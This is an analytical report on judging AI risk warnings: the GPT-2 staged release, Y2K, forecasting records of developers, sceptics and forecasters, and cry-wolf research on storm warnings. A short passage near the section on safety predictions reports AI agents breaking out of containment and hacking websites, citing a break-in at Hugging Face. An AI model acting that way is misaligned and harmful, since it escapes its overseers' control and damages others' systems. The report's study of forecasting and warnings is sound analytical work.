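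### Which numbers decide the GPT-2 case

Both writers' expectations give a rough estimate of the share of harm that withholding could prevent. If a public copy appeared after three months, the delay could block at most a third of the harm over nine months. If half of that harm would have come from groups able to train their own model, the share falls to about a sixth, close to the 20 percent in the earlier example. The next table starts from that example and changes one input at a time.

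| Change from the starting case | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None (harm 100, cost 1, 20 percent prevented) | 5% |
| Copies spread quickly, so withholding prevents 5 percent | 20% |
| Other developers also hold back, so it prevents 50 percent | 2% |
| The harm is mostly extra spam, at 20 | 25% |
| The harm could be a swung election, at 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Lost research and defences raise the cost to 5 | 25% |
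| Practising release norms is worth 0.5, halving the net cost | 2.5% |

The size of the harm matters most, because nobody in 2019 could say whether to expect spam or a stolen election, and the break-even probabilities for those two differ by a factor of 50. The share of the harm that the delay would prevent matters second most. The drawbacks of the delay were probably small, because researchers had a smaller version of the model at once, and Howard estimated that a laboratory that badly needed the full version could build it for about $100,000. OpenAI never gave its own probability of harm. On the starting figures, withholding the full version in February was right for anyone who saw at least a 5 percent chance of serious harm within nine months. Five percent was a defensible guess for a new kind of tool, but someone who expected only spam had good grounds to reject the delay.

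Zelikman's argument about norms would justify withholding even a model OpenAI knew to be harmless, if the benefits of practice outweighed the harm of delay. GPT-2's harmlessness would then not count against the decision. The same reasoning could excuse any publicity stunt, so a company that relies on it should say openly that it is running a drill. OpenAI partly did so by calling the decision an experiment. There were signs that others would join in. OpenAI reported that by August 2019, the AI company Hugging Face and the makers of a similar model called Grover had also held back the large versions of their models. *How to Share Dangerous AI* adds that some groups that copied GPT-2 also chose a staged release.

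OpenAI also made more than one decision in those nine months. It reviewed the matter in May and August, and each time the relevant facts had changed. Once comparable models were public in August and September, withholding could prevent almost no harm, so no probability of harm could justify it. OpenAI wrote in November that it had kept to its plan anyway, to give researchers "a test case of a full staged release process". Only the argument about norms can therefore justify the last two months of withholding, while the first six can also be defended as giving some protection against misuse.

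### Objections to the standard

Critics can fairly complain that this standard excuses any failed warning. Anyone who warned of a disaster that didn't happen can say the precaution was reasonable at the time, and nobody can examine a private hunch. The remedy is for developers to state probabilities in advance. Even when they don't, the precaution implies a minimum probability. On the starting figures, delaying a release is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is at least 5 percent, so a developer that withholds a model must believe the chance is at least that high.

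That implied figure can be tested, because a precaution that prevents only 20 percent of the harm leaves the other 80 percent. If the figure is right, about 4 percent of such cases should end in visible harm. Sixty independent cases without any would be hard to explain by chance, and would count against the figure unless the developer can show that its precautions prevented nearly all the harm.

Precautions also have drawbacks for other people, which the developer may not count. The Gradient quotes Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher who supported the decision, as saying he was sad for the "tinkerers" who could no longer build on GPT-2. Howard's point about defenders is more serious. If withholding weakened the defences more than it slowed the attackers, the share of harm prevented would be negative, and the precaution would be wrong however probable the harm was.

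The usual answer is to give selected defenders early access, as OpenAI did with several research groups. But the developer then chooses who can check its warning, and testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets access. That would reduce the problem but make the release slower and more expensive.

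A third objection, that repeated false alarms show the probabilities were too high, is correct, and the standard allows for it. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are proper evidence over a series of similar decisions, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck shows how many are red. They also accept judging by results when the judge can't tell what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. Both conditions often apply to companies that keep their test results private.

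Suppose a developer's 5 percent estimate is as well founded as if it rested on one harm in 20 earlier releases. Twenty more comparable models are then released without safeguards and cause no harm. The estimate should fall to one in 40, or 2.5 percent, and the same precaution is no longer worth taking. The dispute is then about which models count as comparable. Harmless releases of models like GPT-2 are good evidence about the next model of that size, but weak evidence about one that can find unknown software flaws.

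### The Year 2000 repairs

The best-known dispute over a precaution that no disaster followed is about the Year 2000 bug. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they might read January 1, 2000, as a date in 1900. After warnings of power cuts and paralysed banks, governments and companies spent, by most estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the fault. Only scattered failures occurred on the day. Critics called the alarm a costly mistake and pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea had spent far less and had about as few problems. Those who had done the repairs replied that little went wrong because of their work.

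The fault was real, and engineers could show it in advance by setting a computer's clock forward and watching the program fail. It also did some damage, as in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of about 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. Where a bank's main ledger failed the clock test, harm was almost certain without a repair and the repair prevented nearly all of it, so the repair was right whatever happened in Italy. Waiting had no option value either, because nobody could postpone the date.

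People still dispute whether it was worth spending money on Y2K repairs to systems that could have been fixed cheaply after they broke. The experience of countries that spent little is good evidence that some of this money was wasted, though weaker than it looks, because those countries relied less on old custom-built software and received products that foreign suppliers had already repaired. A critic can reasonably say that many organisations overspent, but not that the repairs were pointless. In February 2019, OpenAI had no equivalent of the engineers' test of setting a computer's clock forward to 2000. It could show that GPT-2 wrote fluent text, but not that anyone would do harm with it, so its estimate of the probability of harm was a guess in a way that the engineers' estimate of failure was not.

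### Amodei's account of 2023 and 2024

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei explained why Anthropic had not pressed for binding rules sooner. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day be able to produce biological weapons that threatened millions of people, but less clear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He argued that laws written then would probably have imposed pointless work and missed the main risks, so Anthropic settled on transparency laws to keep options open and provide evidence for better rules.

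In terms of the decision rule, he was saying that the harm was large but early laws could prevent only a small share of it. He bases this on experience with Anthropic's own safety framework. When the list of requirements is fixed, he writes, those that turn out to matter little can end up taking 95 percent of the effort. A company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can change a law. Releasing GPT-2 could not be undone, and laws are hard to undo, so the same reasoning about reversible options favours holding back on rules here.

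An obvious weakness of the account is that Amodei wrote it after Mythos Preview. Fischhoff's students would also have said "It was clear" about the Gurkha war in hindsight, so a checker should compare the account with what Amodei said at the time. It fits his 2023 testimony, in which he warned of a biological danger, and his 2024 interview with Ezra Klein, in which he admitted that proof was lacking. But at the 2023 hearing he also asked Congress for mandatory testing before release, which is a binding rule. His preference for transparency must have come later, and the word "ultimately" in the essay obscures that change.

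Waiting can also do harm. The OECD chapter on option value points out that damage from global warming builds up while action is postponed, so both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses. Amodei fears that the early steps governments are taking are at least a year behind the technology. His defence of transparency also depends on Fisher's condition that waiting must yield new information. The evidence he relies on most, Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws, became public because Anthropic chose to announce it, so it is hard to credit the transparency laws with producing it.

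## Developers' record beside those of sceptics and independent forecasters

How good a developer's forecasts are depends partly on how others did on the same questions. A prediction that came true a year late looks poor by itself, but much better if everyone else was off by ten years.

### Matching the question, the date and the window

For a fair comparison, people have to answer the same question about the same period, at roughly the same time. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok chatbot, guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus, in *Review of past predictions*, contradicted him at the start of 2025. Marcus was right, but he had eight more months of evidence than Musk.

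Experts also break the rule about dates. The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models had become "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared the newest models with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but it is right about the mismatch.

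Sceptics' statements should also be held to the same standard of precision as company warnings. Marcus predicted with high confidence that "reasoning flubs" would persist in generative AI in 2025. Almost nobody would have predicted otherwise, so he deserves about as little credit for this prediction as OpenAI does for expecting AI-written spam.

Some sceptical remarks are not forecasts. Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation between Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell, includes a test in which a chatbot always moves first at rock-paper-scissors, loses every round, and does not work out why. This is a fair observation about the chatbots of the time, but it is not a prediction about later ones.

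### The pace of capability

The widest comparison is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which reviews 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who had overestimated it, and only slightly.

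Some of his evidence comes from a panel in which experts, superforecasters and the public answered the same questions, which is about as fair a test as the field has. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2026. Most of the others forecast lower scores. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, his forecast of 23 percent by the end of 2026 was also well above average, but AI had reached 53 percent a year before that.

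Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is that whatever they promise in six months will take six to 18 months. Even the longest of those delays looks small beside the errors of other forecasters. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. AI solved one of the seven in September 2026, about 28 years sooner. Todd had put the chance of that happening by December 2027 at 7 percent.

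He blames two habits for his forecasts of progress being too slow. After progress sped up in 2024, he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also measured gains in percentage points, although at the bottom of a test's scale a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20 percent.

Jessica Taylor, who grades public AI predictions every year, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *2025 in AI predictions*. She found that most predictions about 2025 overestimated progress, and she rated Musk's guess mostly false and Amodei's forecast about AI-written code false. The two reviews are compatible because they drew on different kinds of predictions. Taylor collects striking predictions that people volunteered, and she points out that such people tend to expect a lot from AI. Todd relied more on panels and surveys, whose members had to answer whether or not they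 had a striking prediction to make.

The same selection affects AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which logs only the "loudest" predictions and had settled five by September 2026. The one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures included Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, describes ChatGPT agent spending 14 minutes trying to pick a value from a drop-down menu. Developers predicted what their models could do in tests more reliably than when the models would be useful.

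### Worried forecasters and the AI 2027 scenario

People who expect AI to be dangerous are a separate group, and their record is better than their critics suggest. Epoch AI analysed a survey that Sage ran in December 2024. Three-quarters of the 421 respondents gave more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to do every human task would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
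|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

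Two of the five forecasts of test results were almost exact, and the largest error was an underestimate of AI's hacking ability. The forecasters were worried about AI, and they clearly overestimated only how much the public would share their concern.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance of a rise in cybersecurity, 65 percent in model autonomy and 30 percent in biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time, because of the low figure for biology. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. OpenAI set the ratings itself, so the respondents were partly forecasting how cautious the company would be.

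Even forecasters this good underestimated AI progress in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, made a forecast for software tasks in January and had to raise it by March. Later in the year, according to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she thought her prediction that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal had also proved wrong, but when she checked, she found that case more ambiguous.

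*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, went further than any survey, describing month by month how AI might become superhuman during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario that February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent. An event the scenario placed in April 2027 would arrive around May 2028 at the first rate and December 2027 at the second.

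Those single figures depend on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66 percent, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75 or 84 percent, depending on whether the mean or the median was used. Todd cites a later figure from the same group, 70 to 90 percent. The scenario was early by all of these measures, but it was closer than the panels that most people would have trusted more. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the leading company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

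### Biology: too slow on tests, too high in the laboratory

In biology, the same kinds of forecaster erred in opposite directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts by 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

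The abstract of the same study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the median respondent's date for that ability as after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, which helped create the test, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025. The median forecast was therefore at least five years too late, even though the respondents knew the subject well.

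A few months later, the institute asked 77 people to predict the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without AI. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks with the trial's result.

| Group | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
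| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters forecast the success rates most accurately and virologists least accurately, perhaps because people who do this work daily forget how hard it is at first. But the virologists' two medians imply the smallest proportional gain from AI, so they were arguably the least wrong about uplift. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

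After seeing the result, 65 of the 77 estimated again the chance of an outbreak in 2028 that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The change was modest given that the trial surprised most of them, but sensible if they thought it was weak evidence about later models or trained attackers.

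Forecasters in the first study estimated that the risk would rise to 1.5 percent once AI matched the virologists. AI did match them, but the second group's starting estimate was still 0.3 percent, on a slightly broader definition of disaster. The two groups contained different people, so this comparison is only suggestive. One explanation is that people asked to imagine an expert-level AI picture a much more dangerous world than the one in which they later read that a model has passed a test. If so, conditional forecasts of this kind overstate how much a new capability will worry the people who make them.

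This comparison includes no developers. Amodei's 2023 warning of a "substantial risk" was about what AI could supply by 2026, and he gave no probability of an outbreak in any year, so nobody can say whether Anthropic's estimate would have been better than 0.3 percent or far worse.

### The sceptics' dated statements

Marcus has made more checkable predictions than most sceptics, and he grades them publicly. He counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Many of them were that an existing problem would continue, so the total overstates his foresight, but a few contradicted confident people in the industry.

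| Statement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Language models will never learn from text that an object moves with the table it sits on (LeCun, January 2022) | Not borne out |
| Deaths associated with chatbots will begin (Marcus, December 2022) | Borne out in 2023, though the causal link is alleged |
| Distribution, which AI does not ease, is the hard part of influence operations (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) | Borne out for the 2024 elections |
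| There will be no artificial general intelligence in 2025 (Marcus) | Borne out |
| No system will do more than four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks by the end of 2025 (Marcus) | Borne out |
| AI company valuations could well start to fall in 2025 (Marcus, medium confidence) | Not borne out at OpenAI, which rose from $300 billion to $500 billion |
| A large cyberattack in which AI plays an important part may well come in 2025 (Marcus, low confidence) | Not borne out that year |
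| Eric Schmidt's forecast for AI in mathematics is "pure fantasy" (Marcus) | Not borne out |
| Transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) | Not yet due |

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* notes that GPT-4 handled such questions easily a year later. LeCun could reply that describing a moving table is different from understanding one, but he had chosen the example because he thought text alone could not teach it.

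The sceptics' predictions fared worst in mathematics. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the breakthroughs when he predicted them in July 2025, and Todd records that Marcus dismissed the prediction. At the end of 2025, nine months before the first Millennium problem was solved, Marcus was also saying that scaling had reached diminishing returns. He did write that he expected his predictions for 2026 to be less accurate than those for 2025.

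Marcus has since reacted more carefully than the charge of moving goalposts suggests. After the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. The bet in Marcus and Brundage (2024), *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, already limited human involvement, since one of its tasks was to make Nobel-calibre discoveries "with little or no human involvement".

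Another task on the list was to turn ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus had already used it as one of five tests for a bet against general AI by 2029, in a Fortune article written with Vivek Wadhwa (Wadhwa, 2022). It now looks like the task AI is closest to achieving. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) allowed that OpenAI's October results might be a real step towards general intelligence, or only a clever use of Lean, a proof-checking language, in a field where answers are easy to verify. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its method nor its failure rate, which is a fair objection to drawing broad conclusions from the results.

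Marcus and the leaders of AI developers have rarely made predictions on the same question. Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Marcus was right to disagree. Marcus was wrong about mathematics, where Schmidt, who no longer runs a developer, held the opposite view.

### "No safety prediction has ever been correct"

Several AI safety predictions have been correct, contrary to a July 2026 claim that none ever has. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, as it is for LeCun's "never". Microsoft's analysts forecast in April 2024 that China would spread AI-made content around that year's elections, and China did. Respondents to Sage's survey thought it more likely than not that OpenAI would give a higher rating for model autonomy, and it did. Marcus, a sceptic, warned of deaths associated with chatbots a few months before the first widely reported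 case.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the moment to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites. He writes that "the wild prophecies have come true", and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fits that description closely. His account is weaker evidence than the other cases, because he is reporting from memory what people would have said, and none of them gave a date or odds.

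No forecast of an AI catastrophe has come true, which may be what defenders of the July claim mean. This is weak evidence against the forecasters, since most such forecasts either gave no deadline or gave one that has not arrived. Forecasts with early deadlines do worst. Brundage wrote in 2025 that AI capable of causing billions in damage or hundreds of deaths would arrive that year, and Taylor marked this as probably false. Mythos Preview appeared three months after the deadline, so Brundage's forecast was early but reasonable, at least about what models could do.

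### Who was closer

The table counts forecasts whose deadlines have passed or whose outcomes are known. It treats *AI 2027*'s capability predictions as one case. The counts show how little evidence there is, but they are not reliable hit rates because the rows mix easy questions with hard ones.

| Kind of question | Developers | Independent forecasters | Sceptics | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
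| Capability | 2, both too early | 11: seven too slow, two close, two too fast | 4: two right, two wrong | Developers, if Todd's wider review is right |
| Danger thresholds | 1, right on Anthropic's own definition | 4: two right, one too low, one too early | None | Developers, on one case |
| Usefulness at work | 2: one wrong, one partly right | 2: one right, one too low | 1, right | Sceptics, on one case |
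| Revenue and valuation | None | 5: four too low, one too high | 1, wrong | Independent forecasters |
| Help in the laboratory | 1, partly right | 1 trial, too high | None | Nobody |
| Misuse and harm | 5: two right, one partly, two wrong | None due | 4: two right, one partly, one wrong | No clear difference |

The sceptics' partial success in the last row is Marcus's warning about AI misinformation, which he concedes has done less harm than he feared. He doubts the technology's abilities but also worries about its effects, so some of his predictions about harm are warnings. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about distribution is the only entry in that row where a sceptic correctly predicted that a feared harm would stay small.

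Developers have an advantage in predicting capability because they see new models months before anyone else, and test scores follow trends that they can measure every few weeks. That knowledge covers only the first step towards a harm. In the earlier invented example of a warner and a sceptic, if both became certain of measured uplift, the warner's estimate of the chance of disaster would rise only from 10.5 to 15 percent, and the sceptic's from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. Their estimates would still be 30 times apart, because they disagree mostly about attackers, materials and defences, which a laboratory's tests barely measure.

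Forecasters also have less practice at predicting harm. Epoch AI suggests that the survey's respondents predicted real-world effects less accurately partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls it "an open question" how results on tests like its own translate into real-world risk.

Harm may not always lag far behind capability. In cybersecurity, extrapolating from the quiet years would have missed the damaging operations of 2026. In biology, after seeing Active Site's result, the institute's forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent if they repeated it in 2030. They also said that a trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it would raise their estimate of outbreak risk in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

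## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

Few people who hear a danger warning know how the company's earlier forecasts turned out. They may remember one or two warnings that seemed to come to nothing, and discount the next. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable of the boy whose neighbours stop coming when he shouts about a wolf. Most of the evidence comes from natural hazards, and especially from American tornado warnings. About three in four of those are false alarms, as Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) note in *Cry Wolf Effect?*

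### What happened after false storm warnings

The effect is easiest to produce in a laboratory. The experiments in Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) began with a simple threat and later added protective behaviour, time pressure and other tasks. He found a strong and reliable effect, and concluded that a few false alarms are enough to leave people unprepared for a later danger. But he used intense threats, partly to reduce the influence of individual differences, and this may make the effect look stronger than it is in ordinary life.

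The evidence from real storms is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more, other things being equal. However, casualty records don't show what people did when they heard the warning.

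For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 weather events, within about a month of each. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The study's coefficients imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of doing anything by about 18 percent, and the odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing by about 39 percent. Only 11 percent of the households sampled responded. The ratio also varied only between the 17 places, so the result rests on far fewer independent comparisons than 804.

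False alarms could make people ignore later warnings by reducing their trust in whoever issues them. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey in which people who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less. People who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. The study connects past errors to future responses, though what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they did.

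Hurricane evacuations gave a different result. In 1996 South Carolina's governor ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, and both came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports interviews with 271 residents of two South Carolina towns less than two weeks after Fran. Forty-two percent had left for Bertha and 60 percent for Fran, and 76 percent had made the same choice both times. Of the residents who said they would stay next time, 81 percent had stayed for both storms, and only a few blamed the false alarms.

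Fran was the stronger storm, so the higher evacuation rate could hide some loss of confidence. Residents also gave official advice little weight. Between 6 and 8 percent named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15 to 18 percent for the Weather Channel. Dow saw this as a significant loss of official credibility, but there was no survey from before Bertha to compare these figures with.

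The largest of these surveys, which Lim and colleagues ran online in 2016 with 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states, found no cry-wolf effect. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether that person took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. But the actual false-alarm ratios averaged about 87 percent, so the study offers little evidence about how people would respond where most warnings were right.

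### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate how often false alarms happened in their area, from 1 (never) to 10. Almost 65 percent answered 1 or 2, although in most of the areas more than half of the warnings were false alarms. After other factors were taken into account, the actual false alarm ratio did not predict people's ratings, and their ratings did not predict whether they acted. Studies using official records and studies using people's impressions can therefore reach different answers without either being wrong. It remains unclear how false alarms could change the behaviour of people who barely notice them. Counties with high ratios may differ in some other way that affects how people respond.

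People also judge false alarms differently depending on the reason for them. When asked to define the term, 41 percent of Trainor's respondents described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35 percent described a warning without good cause, and some said that forecasters had lied. No eruption followed the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano in the Caribbean, but *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) reports that people later judged the evacuation justified. The paper contrasts this with the lasting criticism that followed failures to warn of eruptions elsewhere.

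People's tolerance for false alarms also depends on how disruptive it is to respond. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* argues that a warning system is useful only if acting on an alert does less harm than the damage it prevents, and that every user must therefore tolerate some false alerts. Someone who only has to crouch under a table can tolerate more of them than a family that has to leave its home or a firm that has to stop production.

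### Probabilities in place of yes or no

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested the effect of a warning's wording on students who played the manager of a road company. Each night they decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted cost $5,000 if the temperature fell below freezing, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20 percent. A computer aid gave advice, and LeClerc varied the chance of frost at which it recommended salting, which changed how often it raised a false alarm. Some students also saw the probability of frost.

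The table shows results for 60 nights. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 6, and the cost is what a student's decisions would cost on average, given the true odds.

| Chance of frost at which the aid advised salting | False alarms among its recommendations | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
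| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 64 to 60 percent made no significant difference to trust, compliance or decisions. Adding the probability significantly improved decisions and compliance. The published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), reports that decisions were worse at both very high and very low false-alarm rates. Decisions may have been worse at very low rates because an aid that raises few false alarms also misses more frosts. The participants were students playing for small prizes, so the experiment is better evidence about how to word a forecast than about how people behave in an emergency.

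Other experiments support giving probabilities. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, based on a similar game, reports that advice given with false certainty was less effective than probabilities because it was more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which participants understood warnings with probabilities better, and trusted them more, than the standard map outline, though colour-coding caused misunderstandings.

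Bayes' rule helps explain the advantage of stating a probability. Suppose a listener thinks a warner is equally likely to be reliable, meaning the danger follows 80 percent of their warnings, or an alarmist, for whom it follows 20 percent. After one false alarm, the listener should put the chance that the warner is reliable at only 20 percent. A warner who had said "10 percent" would lose very little credibility when nothing happened, but a listener who took "10 percent" to mean "this will happen" would still count it as a failure.

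Showing people a probability can make them less likely to act on a risk that is small but worth guarding against. In an earlier version of LeClerc's game, salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was above 17 percent, but students who saw the probability were less likely to salt when it was between 17 and 23 percent. Many warnings of catastrophe give probabilities in or below that range. Combining the probability with advice led to better decisions and fewer errors overall. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* also found that the combination kept most of the benefits of each.

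### Which differences matter for AI

None of these experiments or surveys tested a warning from an AI developer, so applying their results to AI takes some judgement about how such warnings differ from the ones studied.

AI warnings are rarer than tornado warnings, which should make false alarms less likely to lead people to ignore later warnings. In the earlier version of the salting game, students followed the aid's advice for only three nights on average before abandoning it, but they found out after each night whether it had frozen. Nobody gets such regular feedback on warnings about engineered pandemics. But when there are few warnings, people can judge all of them by one famous case.

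AI developers' warnings also take much longer to check than tornado warnings. A tornado warning expires within hours, but a warning without a deadline may never be proven wrong. This should make false alarms less likely to put people off later warnings at first, because listeners have no clear moment to feel misled. Later, they could end up judging warners by reputation and headlines, and tornado research suggests that people's impressions of a warner's accuracy can be far from the actual record.

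The effect should be stronger for AI warnings because they reach people worldwide. A false alarm in one county mostly concerns its residents, but anyone can hear about an AI developer's false alarm and hold it against other developers. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's critics cited a warning that OpenAI had made before Anthropic existed.

False alarms should also make people more likely to ignore later warnings when the warner is selling the product. Some of Trainor's respondents accused even a public weather service, which has nothing to sell, of lying. The sociologist Allan Mazur reviewed 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s about technologies such as DDT, nuclear testing and birth control pills, looking for early signs that separated true warnings from false ones. He considered the biases of each warning's main sponsors, among other features. Listeners can therefore reasonably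 ask what a developer gains from a warning.

The effect of false alarms may depend most on what a warning asks people to do. Installing a software update takes little effort, so organisations may do it even if they doubt the warning. Delaying a product or passing a law that constrains a whole industry demands much more, so earlier false alarms should have a stronger effect on those decisions. On this reasoning, false alarms would damage developers' case for regulation more than their requests to fix particular flaws.

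### The 2026 "crying wolf" charge

The closest test came in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview and many commentators connected the decision with GPT-2. Marcus did so after Anthropic sold a version of the model with added safeguards, and a student newspaper, RubicOnline (2026), made the same comparison. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, likened the critics' argument to the fable of the boy who cried wolf, except that the boy "is also trying to sell shares" in the wolf.

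At least one official was sceptical too. According to Entrepreneur, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which the magazine explains as using safety warnings for marketing. That accusation is about motive, so someone could make it even against a company that had never issued a false alarm.

Others thought the earlier case told them little about the new one. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) recalls that the industry "rolled its eyes" in 2019 but says there was real evidence this time, namely thousands of software vulnerabilities. The article also quotes "too dangerous to release" as OpenAI's own description of GPT-2, though the phrase came from a headline. OpenAI's hedged statement was now remembered as a firm prediction that failed, so a developer can lose credibility over a stronger warning than the one it gave.

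This commentary is all anecdotal, so it shows that anyone who wanted to discount the warning could cite the comparison, but not how many people discounted it for that reason. Marcus became harsher on Anthropic only after the release, so both the company's later conduct and his memory of 2019 evidently influenced him.

Some anecdotes suggest the opposite. Banks and politicians took the 2026 warnings seriously, and dozens of organisations accepted Anthropic's offer of early access to Mythos Preview, so the GPT-2 warnings had not made everyone ignore later ones. But those organisations could test the model on their own software, while most of the public had to decide whose claims to believe.

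An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could show people the same warning about AI, remind a random half of them of GPT-2, and vary whether the warning came from a developer or a government institute. Measuring whether participants then made a small sacrifice, such as installing an update or giving up part of a payment, would be more informative than asking how worried they felt.

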